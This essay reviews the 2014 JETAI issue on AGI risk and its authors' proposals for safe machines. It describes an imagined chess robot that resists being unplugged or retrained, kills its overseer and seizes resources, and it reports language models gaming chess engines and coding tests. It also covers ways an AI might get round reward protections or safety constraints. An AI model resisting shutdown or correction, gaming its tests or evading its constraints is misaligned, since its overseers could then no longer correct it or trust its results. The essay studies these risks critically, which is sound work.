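*Minds and Machines* printed Bostrom's and Danaher's papers alongside articles on other subjects. In 2014, JETAI devoted a whole issue to the risks of AGI. Its papers came from AGI-Impacts, the conference FHI held at St Anne's College, Oxford, on 10 and 11 December 2012.

FHI held AGI-Impacts jointly with AGI-12, the fifth annual conference of the AGI community. In *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014), his editorial for the issue, Müller credits that community with starting the connection and reports that the vast majority of AGI-12's roughly 150 participants also attended AGI-Impacts. The audience was very different from the one in Thessaloniki, where many speakers doubted that a machine could think. Speakers on risk could assume that these listeners thought AGI was possible, and had to persuade them only that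 it might be dangerous. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* gives an idea of what such people believed. Of the 60 participants in the previous AGI conference who answered two emailed questions, nearly half expected AGI before 2030 and about 85 per cent expected it to benefit humankind.

### From 39 submissions to nine papers

The conference accepted 11 of the 39 submitted papers (28 per cent) after double-blind review. Omohundro and Bruce Schneier, a security expert who spoke about trust, gave keynotes. Nine of these 13 contributions reached the journal on time and passed a further review by Müller, who also ran them through plagiarism software. The nine included Omohundro's keynote but not Schneier's, so eight of the 39 submissions were published, about one in five. By comparison, 30 of the 39 ordinary talks at Thessaloniki had become chapters.

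The selection was therefore fairly strict, but hardly independent. Müller had organised the conference with Bostrom, and three of the published authors (Armstrong, Sandberg and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh) had helped to run it. Blind review offers some protection against favouritism, but the field was so small that referees could often have guessed who had written a paper.

The call for papers had asked how to predict the impact of intelligent machines, what that impact would be, and how to keep a "non-experimental academic field" rigorous, with safety and control listed last. In February 2013, when Omohundro (2013) posted his preprint, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, the planned issue was still called "Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence". Müller later dropped "impacts" because most submissions were about risks. The change made the title more accurate, but it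 also meant that nobody in the issue set out the benefits that most AGI researchers expected.

### Was it the first conference on AI risk?

Müller (2016), in his editorial for *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the book that grew out of the issue, calls AGI-Impacts the first conference on the risks of AI. The AGI community had already been holding workshops on the future of AI for years. One of them, described on AGI-09's page *The Future of AI*, took place in Arlington, Virginia, in March 2009. In the call for papers, the organisers asked whether self-improving robots could seize power and dominate human society, and promised anonymous review. The programme included a talk by Selmer Bringsjord called "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill Us All" and a panel on "hard takeoff", a very fast rise from human-level AI to superintelligence.

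AGI-11's *Schedule* (2011) lists a similar workshop on 4 August 2011, with a session on the ethics of advanced AGI. Shulman spoke about making machines averse to risk as a safety technique, and Arel about the danger that a machine trained by rewards would become an adversary. Omohundro's slides, *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011), already contained the main proposal of his Oxford keynote. But the session had only 80 minutes for an introduction and eight talks. According to AGI-11's *Workshops/Demos*, people who wanted to speak only had to email a title and an abstract.

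Müller's claim is too strong, because people had met to discuss the subject before. Excluding the workshops because they were attached to a larger conference would also exclude AGI-Impacts. AGI-Impacts was longer and more selective than the 2011 workshop, and it led to a journal issue. It was probably the first refereed conference of that size on the subject.

### A 3 per cent chance of a crash

Müller argues briefly for studying the risk. Human intelligence has no special place among possible levels of intelligence, he says, so machines could be far superior to people. AI seems to be developing faster and faster, and intelligent machines would speed it up further. Here he quotes Good's sentence about the last invention, including the proviso about control that Chalmers and Awret had left out. If such machines arrive, people may lose control of their own fate, which could be an existential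 risk.

He adds that the discussion does not depend on AGI research being on the right path, although it becomes more urgent if success is a real possibility in the coming decades. He cites his and Bostrom's poll of experts, who gave high-level machine intelligence a better than even chance by 2050. But his main argument is that when the stakes include extinction, even a possibility of "say, 3%" justifies research, just as the same chance of a crash would make anyone get off a plane.

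The 2014 wording does not make clear whether the 3 per cent is the chance that AGI arrives or the chance that it ends in disaster. In 2016 Müller reworded it as the chance of "a disastrous outcome", which fits the plane analogy.

The comparison shows well that people need not wait until a disaster is probable before acting. With about 7.2 billion people alive in 2014, a 3 per cent chance of extinction meant 216 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. A few researchers' salaries are a small price by comparison. Chalmers had similarly said that a 1 per cent chance of a singularity would justify the attention of at least a hundred people.

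The comparison is weaker in other ways:

- A passenger who hears of a 3 per cent risk would presumably be hearing about a known fault or a record of accidents. Müller's figure is only an illustration, and a reader who thinks the real chance is one in a billion has no reason to accept it.
- Getting off removes the passenger's risk completely. Research might reduce the risk from AI slightly or not at all. If it reduced the chance of extinction from 3 per cent to 2.99 per cent, it would still save 720,000 lives on average, but someone has to show that it would do even that much.
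- A passenger can get off alone, whereas nobody can opt out of a superintelligence that someone else builds.

Getting off the plane is also more like not building the machine than like studying it. Research is more like asking engineers to inspect the plane before it leaves, which makes sense only if they know what to look for, and Müller was unsure that they did.

### Agents, goals and "theological speculation"

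Müller lists three common ideas for avoiding disaster: making a superintelligence friendly, confining or controlling it, and trusting that it would be good anyway. He objects that all three assume a superintelligence would be an agent with goals, "rather like us". He says it might have no goals or individuality, perhaps because it lacked consciousness, desires or a body. Classical critics of AI such as Dreyfus and Searle, and more recent cognitive scientists, had given reasons to think that AI research was unlikely to produce full agency.

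He also asks whether something must be able to feel pleasure and pain to have goals, rather than just a "utility function" in the technical sense (a rule that scores possible outcomes). If so, people would have to treat a machine with goals ethically, and controlling it would raise its own moral problems.

This question matters much less for the danger machines pose than for how they should be treated, since a machine with no inner life could still do harm. Müller's doubt about individuality is more serious, because many arguments about catastrophe assume one machine with one lasting aim. In 2019, Eric Drexler of the Future of Humanity Institute developed an alternative in which superintelligence consists of many services, such as translation, rather than a single agent. By 2026, companies were running AI models as agents, alone or in large teams, which showed that at least a practical kind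 of agency does not require a body. This did not settle whether such systems have stable goals of their own.

A superintelligence that is not an agent could still be dangerous, but Müller wonders what anyone could know about it. Calling it "intelligent" gives little information, since intelligence is not a simple quantity. Yudkowsky had warned against generalising about all possible minds, and there are even more possible intelligent systems than possible minds. The AI of 2014 did too little to narrow the possibilities. Even if people knew a lot about a far more intelligent machine, they might not be able to understand it.

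Müller concludes that work on the subject risks looking "more like theological speculation than like science or analytic philosophy". Danaher's comparison with sceptical theists, a year later, gave this worry a precise form. Müller still thought cautious progress was better than none. It is unusual for a guest editor to doubt in print whether rigorous work on the topic of his issue is possible, and his doubts weaken his argument from the plane, since research that cannot be rigorous is unlikely to reduce the risk by much. The publisher was less cautious. It promoted Omohundro's paper with a press release headed *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*

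### The chess robot

Omohundro's paper opens the issue and develops his 2008 argument about AI drives through one example, a robot whose utility function rewards it only for winning as many games of chess as possible against good players. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, an excerpt from the preprint, works out what such a robot would do if it were fully rational:

1. If someone unplugs the robot, it will win no more games. It therefore has a reason to prevent this.
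2. If it believes that a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently. Nothing in its utility function counts against murder.
3. It would play better with more computing power, and with money for chess books and tutors. It therefore has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.
4. If someone tries to make it value draughts as well, it will resist, because it would then play less chess.
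5. An improvement to its own design costs something once and pays off for the rest of its existence, so it will want to improve itself early.

The robot would also want copies of itself in different places as insurance. Omohundro says it would behave like "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

He allows that a system would agree to change its goals in some situations, but he regards these as rare. A system with very little money might accept payment to promote an advertiser's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its aims to avoid destruction.

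The argument works for the robot as he describes it. The robot always has another game to win, so Sharadin's point about the stick of gum does not apply. But the description depends on strong assumptions. The robot understands electricity, people and banks, unlike the Go programs that Müller and Cannon discussed. It also plans far ahead and cares only about winning.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro extended the same logic to anything trying to accomplish something, including companies, committees and bacteria. This breadth makes the argument less alarming, because committees tend to preserve themselves but seldom use violence to do so.

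### Building from provably safe systems

Omohundro wanted designers to give machines cooperative goals, and society to back these up with laws and enforcement. He also wanted designers to use formal methods, in which engineers describe a program and the computer it runs on in precise mathematical terms, then prove that the program will always obey certain constraints. The February 2013 excerpts, which include *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, list constraints that early systems should meet. A system should run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably in specified conditions, and improve itself only in ways that keep these constraints in place. As a fallback, it should shut down if anything in its surroundings goes outside narrow limits.

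People would then use these limited systems to design more powerful ones and to prove that those are safe, and so on. Omohundro compares the early systems to the wooden frame that ancient builders used to support a stone arch, which is unstable until complete. The builders removed the frame when the arch could stand by itself. The early systems would also help people model human values and forms of government.

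He acknowledged that a theorem is only as reliable as the model it is about, and that a machine that wants to escape its constraints will look for places where the model is wrong. Cryptographers already had this problem. Researchers had shown that one program could steal a secret key from another on the same computer, even though the two were supposed to be isolated, by observing traces in a shared part of the processor. A machine should therefore want to obey its constraints as well as be provably bound by them.

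Another of his examples comes from Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, who described how to hide a back door in a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for the machine. The compiler would insert the back door into Unix and into every new copy of itself, but the back door wouldn't appear in the source code of either. Engineers could therefore prove the source code correct and still have an insecure system. Omohundro proposed verifying every level, starting with proof-checking programs short enough for people to check by hand. Physical systems would still be uncertain, because a cosmic ray can change a bit of memory, and engineers can only make such failures very unlikely.

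The plan's greatest weakness may be competition, which Vinge had expected to favour dangerous machines. Omohundro's abstract begins by noting that military and economic pressures are speeding up the development of autonomous systems. He also points out that harmful systems have an advantage because they can use their resources without the restrictions that keep other systems safe. His plan therefore needs a way to detect and stop dangerous systems early, and he accepts that this may require pervasive surveillance.

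In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and Omohundro went further and called proof the only path to controllable AGI. They argued that no machine, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. People could even demand proofs from an AI they neither understand nor trust, they wrote, because checking a proof takes little computation. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark predicted that AI would revolutionise automated proofs about code.

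AI had become very good at proofs by late 2026. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation, with a version for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse". This makes one part of Omohundro's plan much more practical. The harder part, which was also a problem for Yampolskiy's safety engineering, is stating exactly what counts as harm.

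### How to judge a prediction

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, took up a problem that runs through the whole literature, which is how to assess claims about machines that do not exist. They divide predictions into four types:

- **Timelines and outcomes** give a date, such as AI passing the Turing test by 2000.
- **Scenarios** say what will follow if something happens. One example is that cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment.
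- **Plans** say that a method will work, such as scanning and simulating a brain.
- **Issues and metastatements** are about the problems of an approach or the whole field. Omohundro's claim about drives is one.

They also distinguish six sources of support: models of causes, extrapolated trends, comparison with similar cases (the "outside view"), philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement.

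They propose their own test for trends, which asks whether the pattern would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. Robin Hanson had predicted the next economic revolution from the dates of earlier ones, such as the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Those dates could easily have been different with another climate or less coal in Europe, so the pattern looks fragile. Moore's law does better, since it is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped computers from improving while technological civilisation continued.

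Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they repeat similar tasks, can break a problem into parts, and quickly learn whether they were right. People who predict the arrival of AI have almost none of these advantages.

### Five famous predictions

Armstrong and colleagues applied their methods to five cases. The last column of the table compares their verdicts with the situation in late 2026.

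| Prediction | Verdict in the 2014 paper | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955: ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as language and abstraction | Reasonable at the time, but very wrong | Machines do these things well, about 70 years later |
| Dreyfus, 1965: AI will run into trouble with ambiguity and context | Remarkably accurate, except that he thought digital computers were near their limits | Digital computers have gone far beyond those limits |
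| Searle, 1980: running a program is not enough for understanding | Implies that the symbol-based AI of his day would fail, which it did, and that brain-like parts would work better, which was too early to judge | The leading systems are neural networks, but they run on ordinary digital chips |
| Kurzweil, 1999: many predictions for 2009 | Surprisingly good | Already settled |
| Omohundro, 2008: AI will develop dangerous drives | Nearly certain that it could, unproven that it would | Some models have resisted shutdown in tests and others have not |

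Searle imagined himself in a room, following written instructions for answering questions in Chinese, a language he did not know. His answers might be perfect, but he would understand none of them, and he argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. He did not mean this as a prediction, but Armstrong and colleagues reasoned that if he was right, and understanding is hard to fake, a team using brain-like parts should beat a team writing ordinary programs. Neural networks have since succeeded without brain-like hardware, which counts against this prediction. Although they borrow an idea from the brain, they are still programs of the kind Searle had in mind.

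Nine volunteers assessed 172 statements from Kurzweil's 1999 book, in random order, and made 531 assessments. Of these assessments, 228 (43 per cent) were true or weakly true, 245 (46 per cent) were false or weakly false, and the rest were unclassifiable. Armstrong and colleagues considered this impressive because many of the statements were specific. Kurzweil had given himself 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147 in his own reviews. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model of steadily improving computers deserved more trust than his judgement of himself.

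The discussion of Omohundro is the most useful for the argument about catastrophe, because it criticises the main premise of another paper in the same issue. Omohundro relied on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which implies that an agent that does not maximise expected utility can be exploited, and he inferred that AI systems would turn themselves into maximisers. Armstrong and colleagues object that people are not maximisers, yet they do not keep losing money. A machine might also see the change as dangerous, since a maximiser sacrifices anything that its utility function leaves out, and the machine might not yet know everything it values. Even a machine that wanted more resources would be a threat only if it was willing to use dangerous means to get them.

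They still found Omohundro's account valuable as a simplified model, much like an economist's supply and demand curves. A designer who thinks a machine will be safe can explain how it differs from the model. They also thought such warnings were more credible because critics kept proposing easy solutions and the people giving the warnings kept finding flaws in them. This is weak evidence, because the people who judged the solutions flawed were also defending the warnings.

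In his editorial, Müller says the five predictions were poor, especially the optimistic ones. This is too harsh on Dreyfus and Kurzweil. When Armstrong posted the paper on LessWrong, a reader raised a better objection, that people still discuss Dreyfus partly because he was right. Five famous cases therefore cannot show how often outsiders beat experts, though they can illustrate a method.

### When will AI arrive?

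The paper's evidence on dates came from a MIRI collection of 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline. Excluding those later than 2100, the predicted dates had a standard deviation of 26 years and showed no sign of converging. Over a third were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Failed predictions had followed the same pattern, which suggests that many forecasters were choosing a convenient number of years rather than calculating a date.

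A further finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. It came from an earlier paper, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), and stood for four years. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. They had apparently used a column for whether the prediction rested on expert authority, so several people, including Kurzweil and Good, counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong then compared the groups properly:

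| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

These percentages come from small numbers, but the groups clearly differ. The AGI researchers resemble the futurists more than they resemble other AI researchers. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and argued that the wider conclusion still held, because experts disagree, many of their past predictions had failed, and expertise at this task is hard to acquire. That argument seems right. The episode also shows the value of publishing data, since the referees had missed the error. According to the dates Armstrong and colleagues give, the journal accepted the paper only four weeks after receiving it and took another year to put it online.

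By late 2026, the common forecast of 15 to 25 years looked much better. Counted from 2012, it meant 2027 to 2037. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down. If so, many forecasters of 2012 will have been right, or even too cautious. But people who said "in 20 years" in 1970 were wrong, and if people make nearly the same forecast every decade, some of them will eventually be right.

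Armstrong and colleagues also distinguished problems that need "grind", or steady work, from those that need insight. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. They wrote that if AI was as hard as that, nobody could say much about when it would arrive. Mathematicians proved the hypothesis with AI in November 2026, so AI that could help with the proof came before the proof itself. Brain emulation, which the paper considered one of the few convincing examples of a route to AI through grind, had still not produced a human-level system by then.

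### Ted Goertzel on narrow and general AI

Ted Goertzel, a sociologist and the father of Ben Goertzel, wrote the issue's other paper on prediction. He argued that most progress so far had come from narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and that further progress would increasingly depend on strong AI, meaning AI with general abilities. He expected this stage to last at least a decade and more likely 25 years.

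According to its abstract, *The path to more general artificial intelligence* compares six applied areas: heart pacemakers, socialist economic planning, computer-based trading, self-driving cars, surveillance (including "sousveillance", in which ordinary people do the watching), and medicine. Goertzel concluded that programmers would have to combine the two approaches to get from narrowly defined tools to software agents that can act independently in complex environments. He thought the time was right because computing power and available data had grown exponentially for 25 years and people understood the logic of intelligence better. The six areas Goertzel chose are a small basis for a forecast about all of AI, although their variety helps.

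He was largely right about the direction. By late 2026, the same general-purpose models wrote software, answered medical questions and worked as agents. He was also right to emphasise computing power and data. His account of how the two approaches would meet was less accurate. Engineers developed the general systems mainly by training very large neural networks on the apparently narrow task of predicting the next word of a text, rather than through a better understanding of the logic of intelligence.

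## Proposals in the journal issue for safe or moral machines

The JETAI papers on prediction did not settle when AGI would arrive or how dangerous it would be. Five of the six remaining papers are about making such a machine safe or moral, and Sandberg's is about how people should treat a machine that might be able to suffer. Only one of the six reports experiments.

### Brundage on machine ethics

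Yampolskiy had rejected machine ethics altogether in his 2011 conference chapter. Miles Brundage reached a milder conclusion in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014), arguing that moral principles could make a machine more likely to behave well in some situations but could not guarantee good behavior. Some obstacles come from ethics and others from the limits of computation, and they need different remedies.

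The obstacles in ethics would remain even if the machine had unlimited computing power. Suppose a patient refuses a medicine that her care robot knows she needs. The robot has reason to respect her choice and reason to protect her health, and thoughtful people disagree about which matters more. Further calculation will not settle that disagreement. Designers could train the robot on people's judgements about past cases, but those judgements also conflict and may be a poor guide to new situations. In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller describes the limits Brundage found as serious and deeply rooted in the nature of ethics.

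The computational obstacles would remain even if everyone agreed on one moral theory. A machine told to choose the action with the best consequences cannot examine every possibility. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, gives the example of someone who owns 1,000 books and wants to keep the best 500. There are more than 10²⁹⁸ possible selections, while one estimate puts the computational capacity of the entire universe at 10¹²⁰ operations. A moral machine therefore has to use shortcuts, which sometimes fail. Better hardware and software can reduce these failures, but a disagreement about values requires some kind of compromise between people.

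Brundage also argued that machine ethics would not ensure good results for society even if engineers solved all its technical problems. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) later gave a concrete reason, reporting three experiments in which it was remarkably easy to modify an ethical robot so that it behaved competitively or even aggressively. The ability to work out what would help a person also lets a robot work out what would harm them, so someone only has to reverse its preference to make it harmful.

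Brundage's main conclusion, that machine ethics cannot guarantee good behavior, is convincing but modest, since nothing guarantees that people will behave well either. It is a good reason not to rely on machine ethics alone to control a superintelligence, but it hardly justifies leaving machine ethics out of a care robot.

### Yampolskiy on machines that cheat

Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* discusses machines that score well without doing what their designers wanted. This is usually called "wireheading", after 1950s experiments in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the reward areas of rats' brains. The rats could stimulate themselves by pressing a lever. They crossed an electrified grid to reach it, ignored food and water, and eventually died. Yampolskiy compares such machines to counterfeiters, who make money without producing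 the things money is supposed to pay for.

He knew of only two historical examples in machines, both from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s. Eurisko could rewrite its own rules for making discoveries. Lenat sometimes left it running overnight and found in the morning that it had shut itself off. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making productive discoveries.

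Some invented numbers show why shutting down was then the best choice. Suppose a night's work produces 5 discoveries and 20 errors:

| Scoring rule | Score for working | Score for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A discovery earns 10 points and an error costs 1 | 50 − 20 = 30 | 0 |
| A discovery earns 10 points and an error costs 10 | 50 − 200 = −150 | 0 |

Under the second rule, a program that does nothing gets the better score, even though Lenat wanted discoveries. In Eurisko's other case, a rule searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of those that had proposed them. It received a very high rating because it seemed partly responsible for everything that went well.

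By 2025 such behaviour was no longer rare. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research reported that some language models, told to beat a strong chess program, edited the file that recorded the position instead of winning by legal moves. The same year, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model in training sometimes made programming tests pass without solving the tasks. An agent can cheat without changing its own reward mechanism, so these results support Yampolskiy's worry about imperfect measures of success more than his worry about machines that rewrite their goals.

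Yampolskiy reviews the known remedies and finds a flaw in each:

| Remedy | Yampolskiy's objection |
|---|---|
| Hide the reward function or make it impossible to edit, as Lenat did with Eurisko | A superintelligence might break the protection or influence its designers |
| Reset the reward function after a short time | The machine could make one temporary change after another |
| Make the machine indifferent to changes in its goals | It could get around this indirectly or through someone else |
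| Let machines compete, so that those that cheat fall behind | A single dominant machine would have no competitors |
| Let the machine learn what to value | It might learn to value the wrong thing |
| Define the goal by the state of the world instead of by a score | Nobody knows quite how to do this |

Many researchers thought a sufficiently intelligent machine would refuse to wirehead. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, would see that increasing its count of victories does not win any games. Yudkowsky's example was Gandhi, who does not want people to die and so would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill them.

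Yampolskiy replies that a real Gandhi would not know exactly what the pill did. He concludes that even a superintelligence that judged changes to its goals with 99 per cent accuracy would go astray as soon as someone turned it on, because it would make trillions of decisions a second.

This conclusion does not follow, because very few of those decisions would be about changing the machine's goals. A machine that considered one such change a day, and misjudged one in a billion, would make its first mistake after about 2.7 million years on average. Gandhi could also refuse any pill whose effects he did not know. But a machine that refused every change it did not fully understand might never improve itself much, so the problem is still serious for the machines Good had in mind.

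The computer scientist Bill Hibbard defended one remedy for wireheading, which is to define an agent's goals by the state of the world. He accepted that this requires an accurate model of the world, but pointed out in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, it may shoot itself if it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

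Yampolskiy also worried about machines that take instructions literally. He described the Open-Source Wish Project, whose members tried to word wishes so that nothing could go wrong. Their wish for immortality specified the healing rate of the wisher's body and the international standard definition of a day, but it still drew a long list of corrections. Yampolskiy suggested developing a language without ambiguity, but admitted that longer and more formal wishes leave more room for a critical mistake. Later language models usually interpreted ordinary instructions correctly, but some cheated anyway, which clearer wording would not have fixed.

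### Goertzel's GOLEM

Ben Goertzel had been thinking for years about what happens to a machine's goals when it keeps rewriting itself. Goertzel (2008), in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, calls the danger "goal drift". A system starts with one main goal, changes its code many times for good reasons, and ends up with a different goal as an unintended result. His JETAI paper proposes a design called GOLEM, the Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture. It is a "meta-architecture" because engineers could build it around many different kinds of AI. The main parts are:

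- **The operator** is the program that controls the system's behaviour at the moment.
- **The historical repository** records what the system has done and what happened around it.
- **The predictor** estimates what would probably happen if a different program became the operator.
- **The goal evaluator** scores those possible futures by the system's goals.
- **The searcher** looks for better programs.
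- **The tester** checks a new predictor by having it "predict" events that are already in the repository.
- **The meta-operator** decides which programs to install.

When GOLEM's searcher finds a candidate for a new operator, the predictor estimates what it would do, the goal evaluator scores the results, and the meta-operator installs the candidate only if it scores better than the present operator. The system can also replace its predictor and searcher, so it can become better at improving itself. Its goals should survive because it judges every change by the goals it already has. Eurisko lacked this protection because it could change the standard by which it judged its own work. GOLEM's goals can also include keeping this arrangement, which gives it a reason to keep the parts that protect those goals.

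The design depends heavily on the predictor. The tester can show that a predictor would have done well in the past, but a much more intelligent operator may do things unlike anything in the repository. A predictor could pass every test and still wrongly predict that such an operator will serve the goals, and the goal evaluator would then give that operator a high score.

GOLEM would also preserve a bad goal as reliably as a good one. Someone would have to choose goals that remain acceptable when a far more capable machine pursues them, and if the design worked as intended, people could not easily correct a mistake. Goertzel hoped that the system would probably be beneficial and almost surely not destructive, but he argued for this only informally and gave no proof.

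### AIXI and learning values from others

Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI does not know what kind of world it is in. It considers every computer program that could have produced its experience so far, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the action that leads to the most expected reward. In slightly simplified notation, its action yₖ at step k is:

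yₖ = arg max over Y of [ max over p of Σ over q of 2^(−l(q)) × V(p, q) ]

- Y is an action that AIXI could take next.
- p is a plan for behaving, written as a program, that fits AIXI's past actions and takes action Y next.
- q is a program for a possible world that fits everything AIXI has observed, including its rewards.
- l(q) is the length of q in bits, so each extra bit halves a world's weight.
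- V(p, q) is the total reward from step k up to some future limit if AIXI follows plan p in world q.
- "Arg max" means the action for which the quantity in brackets is highest.

Suppose only two worlds fit AIXI's experience, one described by a 10-bit program and the other by a 12-bit program. AIXI gives the first world four times as much weight because its program is two bits shorter. Action A would lead to a reward of 5 in the first world and 0 in the second, so it scores 4 × 5 + 0 = 20. Action B would lead to a reward of 2 in the first and 16 in the second, so it scores 4 × 2 + 16 = 24, and AIXI chooses B.

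No one can build AIXI because, as Heinisch notes in *Universal agents and utility functions*, it needs infinite computing power and a "halting oracle", an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever finish running. AIXI is still useful because people can reason exactly about what it would do. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter imagined putting it into a humanoid robot. The robot would start with essentially no knowledge of the world, and much of its character would depend on its upbringing.

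Potapov and Rodionov worried that the V in the formula consists entirely of reward. However carefully people chose the rewards, AIXI would get more by seizing the reward channel or forcing people to send high rewards. They proposed using rewards only at first, to help an "infant" machine learn which states of the world are valuable. The machine would then pursue those states directly. As its understanding grew, it would learn more abstract values that built on the earlier ones, much as parents teach older children by appealing to things the children already care about.

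They tested a simple version in artificial environments with ten levels of five states each. The learner earned ordinary rewards as it moved through the levels, but one state on the last level was dangerous. During training, a "social" reward of −100 warned the learner about it. Potapov and Rodionov then changed the ordinary rewards at random and compared three learners, which reached the dangerous state at the following rates:

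| Environment | Still received social rewards | Social rewards stopped | Social rewards stopped, but learner kept the values it had learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions have fixed results | 2.1% | 30.2% | 2.1% |
| Actions have uncertain results | 9.2% | 78.4% | 8.9% |
| Uncertain results, more regular layout | 3.1% | 60.0% | 2.1% |

The learner that kept its values avoided the danger about as well as the one that people continued to warn. This shows that a system can remember a lesson when its other incentives change. Because the dangerous state was in the same place throughout, the experiment did not show whether the system could recognise a new danger of the same kind.

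In another experiment, a machine learned what another agent valued without seeing that agent's rewards. It repeated one action in a given state for a while, counted how often that state came up again, and then tried a different action. If the other agent liked the result of an action, it would steer events back towards that state, so the machine used these counts as estimates of the other agent's values and added them to its own rewards. The other agent then did almost as well as when the machine received that agent's rewards directly.

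A machine must also notice that other agents exist. Potapov and Rodionov found that a description of the machine's experience that included another agent was longer at first, because it had to cover that agent's behaviour. After enough experience, it became shorter than a description without the agent, and AIXI gives more weight to shorter descriptions. They used the term "ethical bias" for a built-in readiness to describe the world in terms of agents.

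Potapov and Rodionov's approach would work well only if the machine learned from agents with good values, and they initially assumed that the other agents' values were perfect. Real people have bad habits and want incompatible things, and a machine that copies what people do may not learn what they would approve of. Potapov and Rodionov also thought that an infant machine would be too ignorant to form dangerous plans, which is reassuring only if its values develop at least as fast as its abilities. They admitted that they had no proof of safety and no rule for combining different people's values. They also wondered whether a machine might regard the whole universe as an agent and adopt its goals, and whether that would be safe.

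### Kornai and Gewirth's argument

All these designers had to give a machine good values or teach it some. András Kornai hoped that a rational machine would have to accept a basic moral principle whatever its values were. He relied on an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth, whose *Reason and Morality* (1978) takes 380 pages to develop it. The speaker can be any agent that acts for purposes and can reason:

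1. I do something voluntarily, for a purpose.
2. I consider that purpose good, by my own definition of "good".
3. I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose at all.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I must therefore claim a right to them, even if I do not yet grant that anyone else has one.
6. My reason for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes. Other such agents have the same reason, so I must accept that they have the right too.
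7. Every agent with purposes therefore has a right to freedom and well-being.

Gewirth called the resulting rule the principle of generic consistency. It requires agents to respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own.

The argument can be applied to Omohundro's chess robot, starting from the robot's reason for resisting being unplugged. If Gewirth is correct, the robot must claim a right to continue operating and must then grant the roboticist the same right, so killing the roboticist would contradict its own reasoning. Kornai notes that Gewirth's "freedom and well-being" resemble Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's intermediate goals. Gewirth starts from much the same premise as they do but reaches a far more hopeful conclusion.

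Kornai wanted what he called a bound, a simple and reliable limit that would rule out the destruction of humanity, rather than a specification of everything a moral machine should do. He proposed turning Gewirth's argument into a formal proof that would bind machines as mathematical impossibility proofs do. For example, no machine can square the circle with ruler and compass, however intelligent it is and whatever its utility function, because mathematicians have proved it impossible.

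He thought only mathematics could be reliable enough. The geological record suggests about one mass extinction every 10⁸ years, and he assumed a processor could perform at most 10⁵⁶ logical operations a year. To be no more dangerous than nature, a machine able to destroy humanity should therefore make no more than one fatal error in 10⁶⁴ operations. The best physical measurements are accurate to about 12 digits, so he concluded that no physical restraint would be reliable enough. But the accuracy of measurements does not limit the reliability of a restraint. A fair coin has less than one chance in 10⁶⁴ of landing heads 213 times in a row, although nobody can measure anything about the coin to 64 digits. His calculation therefore does not show that physical safeguards would fail against a superintelligence, although they may well fail.

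According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could have almost any goal. Kornai argued that Gewirth's argument, if free of error, would "trump" the thesis for machines able to understand the argument. His conclusion requires two steps that many philosophers would reject.

One step in Gewirth's argument goes from needing something to having a right to it. The chess robot could decide that it needs electricity and will fight anyone who cuts off the supply, without thinking that others ought to leave it alone. A human chess player may need to capture the opponent's queen, but that doesn't give the player a right to it. Gewirth defended this step at length. His critic Kai Nielsen thought the conclusion had to be wrong and that the task was to find the mistake.

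The other is the step from accepting a principle to acting on it. No machine can square the circle, but a machine that accepts Gewirth's principle can still kill someone, and will merely have contradicted itself. Kornai recognised this problem, noting that people often live with contradictions and that the pain of doing so is "relatively mild". He suggested solving it with a further theorem, that no system of logic could prove more than its rivals unless it could also prove Gewirth's principle. Machines that respected the principle would then have an advantage over those that did not. Even this would only show that the most capable machines could prove the principle, and they might still ignore it.

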